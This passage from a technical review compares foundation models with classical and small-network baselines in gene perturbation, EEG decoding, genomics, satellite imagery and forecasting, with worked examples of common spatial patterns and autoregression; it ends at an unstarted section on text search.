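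*The Delta Gap* (2026) also suggests that finding a similar experiment helps more than improving the decoder. A simple linear baseline beat all the deep models on single-gene perturbations, and the changes GEARS predicted had a correlation of only 0.076 with the observed ones. Using these predictions only to look up similar perturbations in the training data, then averaging the measured responses, raised the correlation to 0.211. Searching with the true changes, which is impossible in practice, raised it to 0.592. The training data therefore contained good matches that the search with GEARS's predictions missed.

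A simple model can also outperform deep models because it uses a pretrained embedding. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model scored 0.515 on Pearson delta in a cell line absent from training, ahead of 0.460 for the best deep model. The linear model represented genes with GenePT embeddings, which a language model produced from text about the genes, so the result favors a simple predictor but not hand-engineered features.

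Deep models do better on some larger datasets. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a generative network that led on nearly all of 12 metrics on two large datasets and came second on a smaller one. The version tested there had no pretraining, so the result is stronger evidence for deep learning on plentiful perturbation data than for foundation models.

The best case for a foundation model is CellGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, pretrained it on more than 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal in a correlation of expression changes, clearly beating the average response, which recovered 33%. The best earlier model that covers as broad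 a range of perturbations recovered 31%, less than the average response. CellGemma's advantage comes partly from building on this baseline, since it learns to predict only how each response deviates from the average.

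## Brain signals: classical decoders, small networks and EEG foundation models

The baselines for gene perturbation were averages and linear models. Researchers who decode brain signals have developed more elaborate baselines over decades, with a different method for almost every task.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, usually a few hundred times per second. Decoding means inferring from a stretch of recording what a person is imagining, whether they are having a seizure, or whether they have dementia. The skull weakens and blurs the signals, and recordings differ between people and devices. Labels are scarce because someone has to run the experiment or read the recording. But a network can learn from tens of thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG by filling in hidden stretches of signal.

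Classical decoders compute features that people designed for the task and pass them to a simple classifier. Small networks such as EEGNet have a few thousand weights and learn features from the task's labelled recordings. EEG foundation models usually have millions of weights and are pretrained on recordings from many sources. Papers often group classical decoders and small networks as baselines, but only the classical decoders are hand-engineered.

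### How common spatial patterns work

When you imagine moving your right hand, rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second weaken over the left side of your brain's motor area. Imagining the left hand weakens them over the right side. A decoder therefore has to measure how strong the rhythms are in each place, but every electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Common spatial patterns (CSP) finds weighted sums of the electrode signals that separate the useful sources from the rest.

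The decoder first removes all frequencies outside that range. Each trial is then a matrix $X$ with one row per electrode and $T$ columns, one per moment. Every row now averages about zero, so its variance measures the strength of the rhythm. For each class $k$, CSP averages over the $n_k$ training trials to get a covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} \frac{X_i X_i^\top}{T}.$$

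A spatial filter is a list of weights $w$, one per electrode. It turns a trial into a single signal $w^\top X$, whose average variance in class $k$ is $w^\top \Sigma_k w$. CSP looks for weights that make this variance large in one class and small in the other, using the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_1 w}{w^\top (\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)\, w}.$$

The filters $w$ are the solutions of $\Sigma_1 w = \lambda(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)w$, and there are as many of them as electrodes. A filter with $\lambda = 0.5$ is useless because its signal is equally strong in both classes. Filters with $\lambda$ near 1 or 0 separate the classes best, and users typically keep about three from each end of the range.

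Suppose that electrode A lies over the left motor area and electrode B lies nearby. Both pick up the same background signal, with a variance of 8. A also picks up the motor rhythm, with a variance of 4 when the person imagines moving the left hand and 1 when they imagine the right. The covariance matrices are

$$\Sigma_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 8\\ 8 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 8\\ 8 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

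Electrode A alone has a variance of 12 in one class and 9 in the other, so $\lambda$ is only 0.57. The weights $(1, -1)$ subtract B from A and cancel the background. This leaves variances of 4 and 1, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8, and no other weights give a higher value.

The feature from each filter is the logarithm of the variance of its signal. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then assumes that the features in each class follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a shared covariance matrix $S$. It assigns a trial with features $f$ to class 1 if

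$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S^{-1}\left(f - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right) > 0.$$

With one feature, this is a threshold halfway between the two means. If the log variances in the example average $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and $\ln 1 = 0$, the threshold is 0.69, so the decoder labels any trial with a variance above 2 as left-hand.

People chose the frequency range, the feature and the classifier, but the filter weights come from labelled trials. CSP still counts as hand-engineered here, because it learns nothing from a large dataset. With 22 electrodes, six filters have only 132 weights, so a few dozen trials can be enough to fit them. The best weights depend on where the electrodes sit and how each person's head mixes the signals, so filters fitted to some people may work poorly on someone else.

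### Labels from other people or from the user

In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 13 datasets to test how well 12 foundation models, seven small networks and a classical decoder work on a new person. In the cross-subject test, models learned from other people's labelled recordings and then decoded the new person's recordings. In the few-shot test, they learned from a labelled sample of the person's own recordings, with roughly 20 to 100 times less data than in the cross-subject test. For imagined movement, this meant fewer than 30 trials per class.

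Liu and colleagues used a different classical decoder for each task. For imagined movement, they used CSP with LDA. For seizures, they measured the signal's power at each frequency and trained a support vector machine. For the P300, they used xDAWN with LDA. The P300 is a response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus the person is waiting for, and xDAWN finds spatial filters that make this response stand out.

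The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of correct answers in each class. Guessing scores 25 on the task with four movements and 50 on the others. The foundation models are fine-tuned general-purpose models. They do not include MIRepNet, which was pretrained only on imagined movement.

| Task and dataset | Cross-subject: classical | Cross-subject: best small network | Cross-subject: best foundation model | Few-shot: classical | Few-shot: best small network | Few-shot: best foundation model |
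|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four imagined movements (BNCI2014001) | 38.2 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 58.7 | 50.3 |
| Two imagined movements (BNCI2014004) | 73.2 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Two imagined movements (BNCI2015001) | 56.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| P300 (BNCI2014009) | 65.1 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| P300 (BNCI2014008) | 58.7 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 61.6 |
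| Seizures (CHB-MIT) | 69.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Abnormal recordings (TUAB) | 66.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | – | – | – |

CSP beat all of these foundation models on all three imagined-movement datasets when given a few trials from the user, but lost to the best foundation model on all three when given labels from other people. This is expected, since CSP's filters depend on the individual head. On the four-movement task, switching to the user's own trials raised CSP's score by 22 points, even though there were far fewer of them, while the best foundation model lost almost three. Small networks did slightly better than CSP on two of the three datasets in the few-shot test, so methods without hand-engineered features also beat the foundation models there.

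The table is somewhat unfair to the classical decoders. It includes only one per dataset, whereas the other columns show whichever of seven networks or twelve foundation-model versions scored best on the test data. Comparing a single network with a single foundation model avoids this selection between those two groups. EEGNet beat CBraMod, one of the best foundation models overall, in 7 of the 13 comparisons in the table.

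The classical P300 scores also look too low, since two of the four are close to chance. One possible reason is that the stimuli the person is waiting for are much rarer than the others. Unless the user corrects for this imbalance, LDA favours the common class and misses many of the rare responses, which balanced accuracy penalises heavily. LDA must also estimate a covariance matrix from very few trials, and a competent user would normally stabilise that estimate.

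For TUAB, the task is to separate normal from abnormal clinical recordings, and Liu and colleagues used CSP again. But abnormalities don't necessarily change the same rhythm in the same place in every patient, so CSP's score of 66.0% is weak evidence of what other fixed features could achieve. LUNA, the foundation model that came first on TUAB, had an advantage because its pretraining data included this dataset. The best foundation model without that overlap scored 80.5%, one percentage point below the best small network.

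Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, also found that the amount of labelled data matters. They tested models under six protocols, ranging from plentiful data pooled across people to very little data. Fine-tuned foundation models did well when data were plentiful. When data were scarce, they often failed to beat small networks, or even classical decoders, by a statistically significant margin.

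This benchmark included the researchers' own foundation model, ST-EEGFormer, which learned from over 8 million segments by reconstructing hidden parts of them. Yang reports in *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC* that the model's large version had the best average rank. Developers usually know best how to run their own model, so this ranking needs an outside check. Some outside evidence comes from a 2025 competition with more than 1,000 teams, where the researchers used a pretrained model to win one of the two tracks. The task was to predict people's response times, using a dataset of over 3,000 participants. The win supports the finding about plentiful data, but it does not separate the effect of pretraining from everything else the team did well.

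Foundation models can still do well with few labels. Liu and colleagues found that several of them did well with 12 trials per class on a task where people look at lights flickering at different frequencies. They suggest that learning to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal teaches a network about regular rhythms. In *A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models*, Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining reduced the need for labels on tasks that depend on long stretches of recording, but that on tasks with short windows the foundation models only matched networks trained from scratch.

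### Frozen models on dementia and seizures

Liu and colleagues also tested the foundation models with frozen weights. Fine-tuning was significantly better for nine of the twelve models, and freezing was significantly better only for EEGPT. In the cross-subject test on four imagined movements, CBraMod scored 53.0% when fine-tuned and 41.5% when frozen. Frozen scores therefore underestimate what most of these models can do.

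The worst results for foundation models come from a frozen evaluation in *Stress-Testing EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Decoding* (Zare, 2026), the first version of the negative-control study. The task was to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia using recordings from CAUEEG, a Korean hospital dataset. REVE, the largest foundation model tested, reached an AUROC of 56.8%, compared with 76.9% for classical features.

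In the revised version, Zare gave all methods the same 19 EEG channels and left out two others in the dataset, which record the heartbeat and a flashing light. The classical score is now 73.4%. The extra channels may have helped the classical features in the earlier version, although other parts of the analysis may have changed too. The five frozen models, each with its best probe, score between 52.7% and 67.7%. The gap is smaller than before the revision, but the classical features still score higher than all five models.

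CAUEEG recordings are not labeled by patient, so one person's recordings could end up in both the training and test data. Zare checked for this effect using 172 test recordings marked as having no such overlap. Classical features scored 71.7% on them and REVE scored 56.5%, so repeated patients do not explain the gap.

Zare also replaced REVE's pretrained weights with random ones. A random network still transforms the signal in a fixed way, and a classifier can sometimes use the result. On the dementia task, the random version scored 66.7% and the pretrained version 57.0%, so pretraining had made the embeddings less useful for this task and this probe.

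For every model tested, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings could tell perfectly which of two datasets a recording came from. The datasets differ in devices, preprocessing and patients, so the test cannot show which of these differences the embeddings reflect. But such differences can dominate an embedding even when they are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Pretraining was much more useful for detecting seizures in recordings from 23 children. REVE scored 79.3%, compared with 69.1% for its random version and 73.9% for the stronger set of classical features. The 95% confidence interval for REVE's lead over the classical features runs from −0.4 to 11.2 points, so this small sample cannot establish that the lead is real.

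Data preparation also put the classical features at a disadvantage. Seizures can produce unusually large voltages, but Zare rescaled each recording segment separately, which removed differences in overall amplitude between segments. As a result, neither the classical features nor REVE could use one of the most obvious signs of a seizure, but a doctor or engineer designing features for this task would probably have kept it.

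### Automated tuning of small networks

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can try many settings. In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) tested how much this tuning matters with five small networks and four foundation models. They did not include a classical decoder, so their results concern only the value of pretraining and large models.

Wang and colleagues tuned the small networks with ASHA, an automated search that trains many configurations briefly and continues only those with the best validation scores. It repeats this selection after each further round of training, so most of the compute goes to promising settings. They then retrained each network with the best settings it found on the training and validation data together, and scored it on the test data.

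The foundation models have a fixed architecture and take a lot of compute to train, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination in a small grid of settings instead. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, they did not tune the foundation models, and they reported whichever version of each small network, default or tuned, did better on the test data. The revision removes both choices, which favoured the small networks.

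In the revised results, the effect of tuning on the small networks' balanced accuracy ranged from −8.6 to +18.2 points. Tuning helped in 11 of 20 cases, hurt in 8 and made no difference in one. For the foundation models, the changes ranged from −4.3 to +8.1 points. Tuning can hurt because the settings that do best on validation data may not do best on new people or recordings, and because ASHA may drop a configuration that starts slowly.

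The largest gain from tuning was EEGNet's on BCI IV 2b, a dataset of imagined left-hand and right-hand movements. Its score rose from 49.8% with default settings, no better than guessing, to 68.0%. A paper that used the default EEGNet could have reported that any of the foundation models beat it. The default score was so low that the settings probably did not suit these data at all, so this gain is a poor guide to how much tuning usually helps.

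| Dataset | Best tuned small network | Best tuned foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| TUEV (six types of clinical event) | TS-SEFFNet, 48.6% | EEGPT, 56.2% |
| TUAB (normal or abnormal) | MSCFormer, 79.7% | LaBraM, 80.8% |
| BCI IV 2b (two imagined movements) | EEGNet, 68.0% | NeuroLM, 61.0% |
| SEED-IV (four emotions) | CSPNet, 36.9% | EEGPT, 38.9% |

The foundation models scored higher on the two large clinical datasets, TUEV and TUAB, though by only about one point on TUAB. The difference on SEED-IV was not significant. EEGNet led by seven points on BCI IV 2b, partly because of bad luck in tuning the foundation models. NeuroGPT scored 64.5% with default settings but 60.2% after tuning, so EEGNet's lead over the best version of any foundation model is 3.5 points.

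BCI IV 2b is the same dataset as BNCI2014004, which Liu and colleagues used. Both teams trained on some people and tested on others. LaBraM narrowly beat EEGNet in Liu and colleagues' test, 77.0% to 76.4%, but lost by a wide margin in Wang and colleagues' tuned comparison, 54.4% to 68.0%. The teams used different sessions and prepared the recordings separately, and Wang and colleagues used only two seconds of each trial. Whatever the cause, the difference between laboratories is larger than any gain Wang and colleagues got from tuning.

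Wang and colleagues also trained each foundation model's main network from scratch on the task. On BCI IV 2b, every model scored at least 1.7 points lower on all three metrics without pretraining. Pretraining therefore helped the large networks, though EEGNet still beat them on this dataset. Pretraining can make up part of a large network's disadvantage when there are only a few thousand training trials, without making it the better choice.

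### A larger benchmark with the opposite result

The best evidence for EEG foundation models comes from EEG-Arena, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. It compares 30 foundation models with 25 baselines on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. The foundation models beat strong baselines on most tasks.

The comparison is careful. Chen and colleagues use the same training, validation and test data for all models on a task, and pick each model's checkpoint by its validation score. They exclude a model's result if its pretraining data overlap with the task's dataset. The two groups are similar in size, with 30 and 25 models, so neither is much more likely to take first place by luck. The comparison also includes more baselines than earlier EEG benchmarks, so a shortage of small networks is unlikely to explain the result.

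Newer models probably account for part of the difference from the other studies. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested REVE, which was pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG, compared with about 2,500 for LaBraM. Chen and colleagues found that results kept improving as they added pretraining data with the architecture fixed, but models with more parameters were not consistently better. In the earlier *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025), fine-tuned foundation models gained only 0.5% over conventional deep networks on tasks such as memory and sleep staging.

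Using a newer model does not guarantee good results, though, as REVE also did badly on dementia. Zare froze its weights, while Chen and colleagues compared pretraining with training the same architecture from scratch, which means updating the whole network. Liu and colleagues' results show how much freezing the weights can affect performance. The Korean recordings may also be unusually hard for these models. *EEG-Bench* (2025), which covers 11 diagnostic tasks, found that simpler models often remain competitive, particularly when the clinical data differ from the training data.

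The studies disagree about whether pretraining helps more when labels are plentiful or scarce. Chen and colleagues found that it helped more, and more consistently, as labelled data increased, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for plentiful data. Wang and colleagues concluded that pretraining is indispensable when labels are scarce. However, their small and large datasets differ in task as well as size, and one of their largest gains from pretraining, 14.8 points for EEGPT, was on the large TUEV dataset. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is therefore more convincing for a typical fine-tuned model.

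How the electrodes are wired may also matter. In a bipolar recording, each channel is the difference between two electrodes, whereas other recordings usually measure every electrode against a common reference. The foundation models' advantage in EEG-Arena was clearest in recordings that were not bipolar. BCI IV 2b, which has only three channels, and the CHB-MIT seizure recordings are both bipolar. Small networks beat the foundation models on BCI IV 2b in Wang and colleagues' study and on CHB-MIT in both of Liu and colleagues' tests.

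These results don't settle how foundation models compare with hand-engineered features, because only one of EEG-Arena's 25 baselines is a traditional method and the other 24 are deep networks. One method is unlikely to be a strong baseline for seven kinds of EEG task, and Liu and colleagues used six classical decoders for their tasks. Their study is still the direct comparison for imagined movement with a few dozen trials from the user, and it found that CSP and LDA beat the best general-purpose foundation model by two to ten points.

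## Genomics, satellite images and forecasting: foundation models against models trained only on the task

Small networks trained on a single EEG task often kept up with pretrained ones. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested whether the same is true for DNA sequences, satellite images and forecasting. They compared foundation models with the ordinary supervised workflow of choosing, tuning and training a model using only the target task's data.

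In genomics and satellite imaging, this workflow produces a small tuned network that learns its own features. The study therefore tests pretraining more than it tests hand-engineered features. Only the forecasting baseline is a classical method, a weighted sum of past values, with weights also fitted to the task's data.

| Field | Tasks | Best pretrained model | Tuned baseline without pretraining |
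|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score, higher is better) | 18 | Caduceus-PH, 0.725 | DASHA, 0.761 |
| Satellite images (average accuracy, higher is better) | 9 | DOFA-Large, 78.80% | DASHA, 77.85% |
| Forecasting (average error, lower is better) | 28 | TTM, 0.538 | Auto-AR, 0.551 |

### Adapting a convolutional network to the task

A convolutional network slides filters along its input, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values it reads. The kernel size $k$ is the number of positions a filter reads, and the dilation $d$ is the spacing between them, so the filter spans $(k-1)d+1$ positions. On DNA, a filter with $k=7$ and $d=1$ spans seven neighbouring bases, the letters of the sequence. With $d=15$, the same seven weights span 91 bases and can relate bases that are far apart. Standard networks use filter sizes chosen for photographs, which may not suit other data.

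DASHA, the pipeline by Xu and colleagues, starts with a standard network and searches for a good kernel size and dilation for each layer. Training a separate network for every combination would take far too long, so the search trains the candidates together in one shared network. ASHA, the automated search that Wang and colleagues used for EEG networks, then tries 200 training configurations for at most 20 epochs each. The pipeline makes every choice using validation scores and trains the best configuration for 200 epochs.

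On the satellite tasks, the standard wide ResNet averaged 73.97%, and adapting it with DASHA raised the average to 77.85%. A paper that used the standard network as its baseline would have reported that DOFA-Large led by almost five points, but its lead over the adapted network is one point.

### What each side spent

The foundation models and the models trained only on the task were not tuned the same way. For genomics, Xu and colleagues took most of the foundation models' scores from published tables, so the tuning behind those scores was done by other researchers. For satellite images, they fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, trying four learning rates for each, compared with 200 configurations and an architecture search for DASHA.

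The foundation models, however, used more compute. Tuning DOFA-Large took 75 GPU-hours, while developing and tuning DASHA took 29. Xu and colleagues also used no validation set for the foundation models, following the practice of those models' developers. They therefore presumably chose between learning rates using test scores, which would favour the pretrained side.

These figures leave out pretraining, which is reasonable for a laboratory that downloads a finished model but not for a funder deciding whether to pay for another one. Xu and colleagues report only the amount of pretraining data, such as 174 billion base pairs for the multispecies Nucleotide Transformer and 8 million images for DOFA.

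Pretraining may be worthwhile when labels are scarce. With 20% of the training data, DASHA's genomics score fell from 0.761 to 0.595, while the 500-million-parameter multispecies Nucleotide Transformer fell only from 0.700 to 0.656, overtaking it. DOFA-Large's lead on satellite images also grew, from 1.0 to 2.8 points. Xu and colleagues still call their baselines competitive, but the reversal in genomics is larger than DASHA's lead over the best foundation model with all the data.

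### DNA: one group of tasks decides the result

The genomics benchmark has 18 classification tasks on sequences of up to 600 bases. Ten concern histone modifications, chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. The other eight concern promoters and enhancers, which control genes, and splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA. Averaging the published task scores separately for the two groups gives a different picture from the overall result:

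| Model | Ten histone tasks | Eight other tasks | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | 0.694 | 0.846 | 0.761 |
| Wide ResNet, not adapted | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.694 |
| Caduceus-PH | 0.635 | 0.838 | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, multispecies (500M) | 0.573 | 0.858 | 0.700 |

DASHA won because of the histone tasks, where even the standard ResNet beat every foundation model on average. The Nucleotide Transformer scored higher than DASHA on all eight other tasks, but by at most 0.032. Some of the scores on these eight are less certain because the published table had mislabelled the promoter and splice-site tasks. Xu and colleagues had to infer the right order, partly from a leaderboard that no longer exists.

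Civale and colleagues' comparison of frozen DNA models with k-mer frequencies is the best evidence on hand-engineered features. Frequencies of 6-mers beat Evo2 on 52 of 57 datasets, DNABERT-2 on 44 and HyenaDNA on 40, but NTv3 on only 13. NTv3 also led on average with all three types of classifier, and its lead was largest with a linear one, so the result does not depend on a probe that handles k-mer counts badly.

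To find out what NTv3 adds, Civale and colleagues shuffled each sequence while preserving its count of every 6-mer, so the change doesn't affect the k-mer baseline. After they retrained the probe on the shuffled sequences, the Matthews correlation coefficient fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. NTv3's embeddings therefore contain useful information about the order of bases that 6-mer counts miss. HyenaDNA's contain some too, but not enough to make up for their other weaknesses.

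Both the k-mer baseline and DNABERT-2 could have done better. DNA has two strands that carry the same information in opposite directions. Counting each 6-mer together with its counterpart on the other strand improved the baseline's results on 20 of the 26 datasets where the strand should not matter. A different way of condensing each sequence into one vector raised DNABERT-2's average from 0.428 to 0.463. Neither change is large enough to alter the overall conclusion.

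*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026), the largest recent comparison, can't extend this result because it has no such baseline. It compared 40 frozen models on 100 tasks, but only with one another. The models' average score fell from 0.488 with the full training data to 0.253 with ten examples. With a single example, promoter and species classification held up best, which the researchers attribute to broad differences in composition such as k-mer enrichment. K-mer counts measure these differences directly, so a simple classifier using them might have done as well.

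The benchmark suggests that the type of pretraining data matters. Enformer, which was trained on measured profiles of activity along the genome instead of on sequences alone, ranked in the middle overall but first on enhancers, on other regulatory tasks and on the binding of proteins that control genes. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) offers a reason why sequences alone may be poor training data. The surrounding bases give little information about a hidden base, so the predictions of a network trained to fill in the gaps stay uncertain, and the network makes little use of the relationships between bases.

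Some researchers have started to strengthen the baselines. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genomic models, tunes six traditional methods on validation data, including a support vector machine on 4-mer frequencies. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) proposes pretraining a network on the task's own sequences before training it on the labels. This tests whether pretraining on a huge outside collection adds anything over pretraining on the task's own data.

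### Satellite images: large leads in colour, smaller ones with every band

Xu and colleagues' satellite tasks make the models look closer in performance than they are. On three of the nine tasks, which involve brick kilns, solar panels and a land-use dataset called EuroSAT, all the models with published task scores exceed 96%, which pulls the averages together. Some foundation models also accept only a fixed set of input channels, so the researchers filled missing ones with zeros. CROMA-Large, another foundation model, leads DASHA by 0.2 points, or by 1.1 points without the two tasks where the zeros may have affected the scores.

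Pretrained models clearly beat fixed features in the newest benchmark. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 100 models, including two without pretraining. One is a hand-engineered baseline that computes summary statistics for each colour band of an image. The other passes the image through random, untrained filters. On six classification datasets with ordinary colour images, frozen DINOv3 features averaged 76.8, random filters 53.4 and image statistics 43.0.

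Satellites also record light that people can't see, such as near-infrared, which healthy leaves reflect strongly. The simple features do much better with these extra bands. On the four datasets that allow a direct comparison, image statistics rise from 46.4 to 62.0, while the best pretrained score rises from 75.8 to 78.4, so the gap shrinks from 29 points to 16. On a fifth dataset, on identifying tree species, random filters reach 64.2, compared with 64.6 for the satellite model TerraMind and 62.2 for DINOv3, which learned from web images.

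A gap of 16 points is still large, but band statistics are among the simplest features to compute. A specialist would add texture measures and band ratios that indicate vegetation, so the benchmark doesn't show how far strong hand-engineered features fall short.

Extra bands also complicate comparisons between pretrained models. In outlining flooded areas, OlmoEarth scores 88.8 and DINOv3 scores 76.3, but OlmoEarth received all the bands it supports and DINOv3 only red, green and blue. The extra input may explain much of that lead. Giving DINOv3 the other bands might not help, though, since 49 of 53 natural-image models did worse at classification with all bands than with three. On high-resolution aerial and satellite photographs, models pretrained on natural images beat the satellite models by 1.5 to 4.0 points.

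Foundation models for satellite images are hard to run correctly. A score could change by up to 37.5 points depending on whether Lehmann and colleagues scaled the inputs with statistics from the dataset or from the model's pretraining data. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and several found mistakes in how it prepared the images.

*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) corrects the unequal tuning by allowing every model at most 16 tuning trials per dataset. It chooses settings on validation data and repeats the final training five times. Satellite models lead on tasks that need many bands, and natural-image models lead at high resolution. But neither this ranking nor the one by Lehmann and colleagues includes a network trained from scratch, so it is still unknown whether the latest satellite models beat a network adapted as thoroughly as DASHA. *HyBiomass*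 (2025) does train a U-Net from scratch to estimate forest biomass, but it tunes only the learning rate. Xu and colleagues gained almost four points by tuning much more.

### Forecasting from 512 past values

An autoregressive forecaster predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of its last $L$ values:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\, x_{t+1-i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on the value $i$ steps before the one being forecast, and $c$ is a constant.

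To look further ahead, it treats its own forecasts as if they were observations. Suppose that $L=2$, $c=1$, $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=0.4$, and that the last two values are 10 and then 14. The next three forecasts are

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{x}_{t+1} &= 1 + 0.5(14) + 0.4(10) = 12,\\
\hat{x}_{t+2} &= 1 + 0.5(12) + 0.4(14) = 12.6,\\
\hat{x}_{t+3} &= 1 + 0.5(12.6) + 0.4(12) = 12.1.
\end{aligned}$$

The third forecast already depends only on earlier forecasts, so errors can build up quickly. With $L=512$, the 96th forecast still uses 417 real observations.

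Xu and colleagues' version, Auto-AR, first runs a statistical test to decide whether to model the values or the changes from one step to the next. On every dataset, it modelled the changes. It then sets $L$ using a criterion that favours a close fit but penalises each extra weight. Finally, it fits the constant and the weights, at most 513 numbers.

The test covered seven public datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, at four forecast horizons each. Auto-ARIMA, the usual automated classical baseline, had an average error of 0.896. Plain autoregression with a long lookback and no tuning had 0.556, and Auto-AR had 0.551, so nearly all of the improvement over Auto-ARIMA came from the longer lookback. Auto-ARIMA software typically uses at most about five past values, which on hourly data does not reach back to the same time yesterday. This makes it a weak baseline, and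 any of the nine foundation models would look good against it.

Xu and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their introduction that the tuned forecaster, Auto-AR, matches or outperforms every open-source foundation model. TTM, a small pretrained network, had a small but consistent lead over it. TTM's average error was 0.538, and its average rank was 2.21, compared with 5.45 for Auto-AR.

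Some of the foundation models had no training on the target series, while Auto-AR learned from the whole training history. For a fairer comparison with these zero-shot models, Xu and colleagues also fitted Auto-AR to only the 512 values that those models receive for each forecast. This version was competitive with the open-source models up to 192 steps ahead but fell behind on longer forecasts.

### Forecasting data that is newer than the models

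Four of the seven datasets come from ETT, a collection of electricity transformer readings from 2016 to 2018. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ETT is in every pretraining corpus. If so, leakage may have helped the foundation models, which would make Auto-AR's results more impressive than they look.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed this kind of leakage by testing only on data after 1 January 2026. They state that all six pretrained models in their comparison were public by then, so none could have memorised the test values. Each model received the earlier part of a series and forecast what came next. The score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's average error divided by the average error of a naive rule on the earlier data. The naive rule repeats the value from one season before, such as the same hour yesterday.

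| Data | Best classical method | Best model trained on the dataset | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
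| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Pretrained models performed best on the first five groups. On electricity, the classical Theta method ranked first, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not significant. On exchange rates, the 13 methods, including the naive rule, did not differ significantly.

The largest gain, 28% on weekly page views, is over classical methods. An LSTM, a small network trained on that dataset, closes about 70% of the gap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ran the classical methods without a seasonal pattern there, because searching for a yearly pattern in weekly data used up the computer's memory. This handicap can't explain the whole gain, since the gain on daily page views was 26% even though the classical methods could use the weekly cycle. On air quality, the best pretrained model beats N-BEATS, a network trained on the dataset, by less than 1%.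 None of the baselines is an autoregressive forecaster with a long lookback like Auto-AR.

A forecasting model can be tested on data from after its release and still have been trained on the same kind of data. Most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, Google's forecasting model, consists of Wikipedia page views up to late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the TimesFM models with Amazon's Chronos models on identical series, so the difficulty of the series could not explain the result. TimesFM was ahead by 0.53 ranks on Wikipedia and by only 0.09 elsewhere. This supports their view that familiarity with a kind of data still helps after a model's release, but the effect is small. Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method on weekly page views by 26%, so TimesFM's particular training data can explain only a little of the pretrained models' advantage there.

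Each probabilistic method also gave a range meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The pretrained models' ranges were too narrow on average. Moirai's contained the true value about 71% of the time, and Theta's about 89%. Someone deciding how much stock or reserve power to hold might prefer Theta for that reason. But the small version of Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model, was faster, taking a median of 0.013 seconds per series, compared with 0.043 for Theta and 3.8 for automatic ARIMA.

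Classical methods did better in another recent test, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had an average MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not significant. A few series account for much of TimesFM-3's higher average error. For short-term interest rates, for example, it projected the 2024 cuts much too far into the future.

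*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) shows why comparing a model's scores on old and new data fails to measure leakage. The newer series in its benchmark were easier to forecast, by about twice the size of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. They instead planted copies of series in a model's training data and counted how many copies it took before the forecasts of those series noticeably improved.

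Researchers who test on newer data can still adjust their methods after seeing the outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which forecasts the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, limits this freedom by registering the comparison in advance. It also keeps a separate log of forecasts issued before most of the hours they cover.

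## Text search: word-matching scores against neural embeddings

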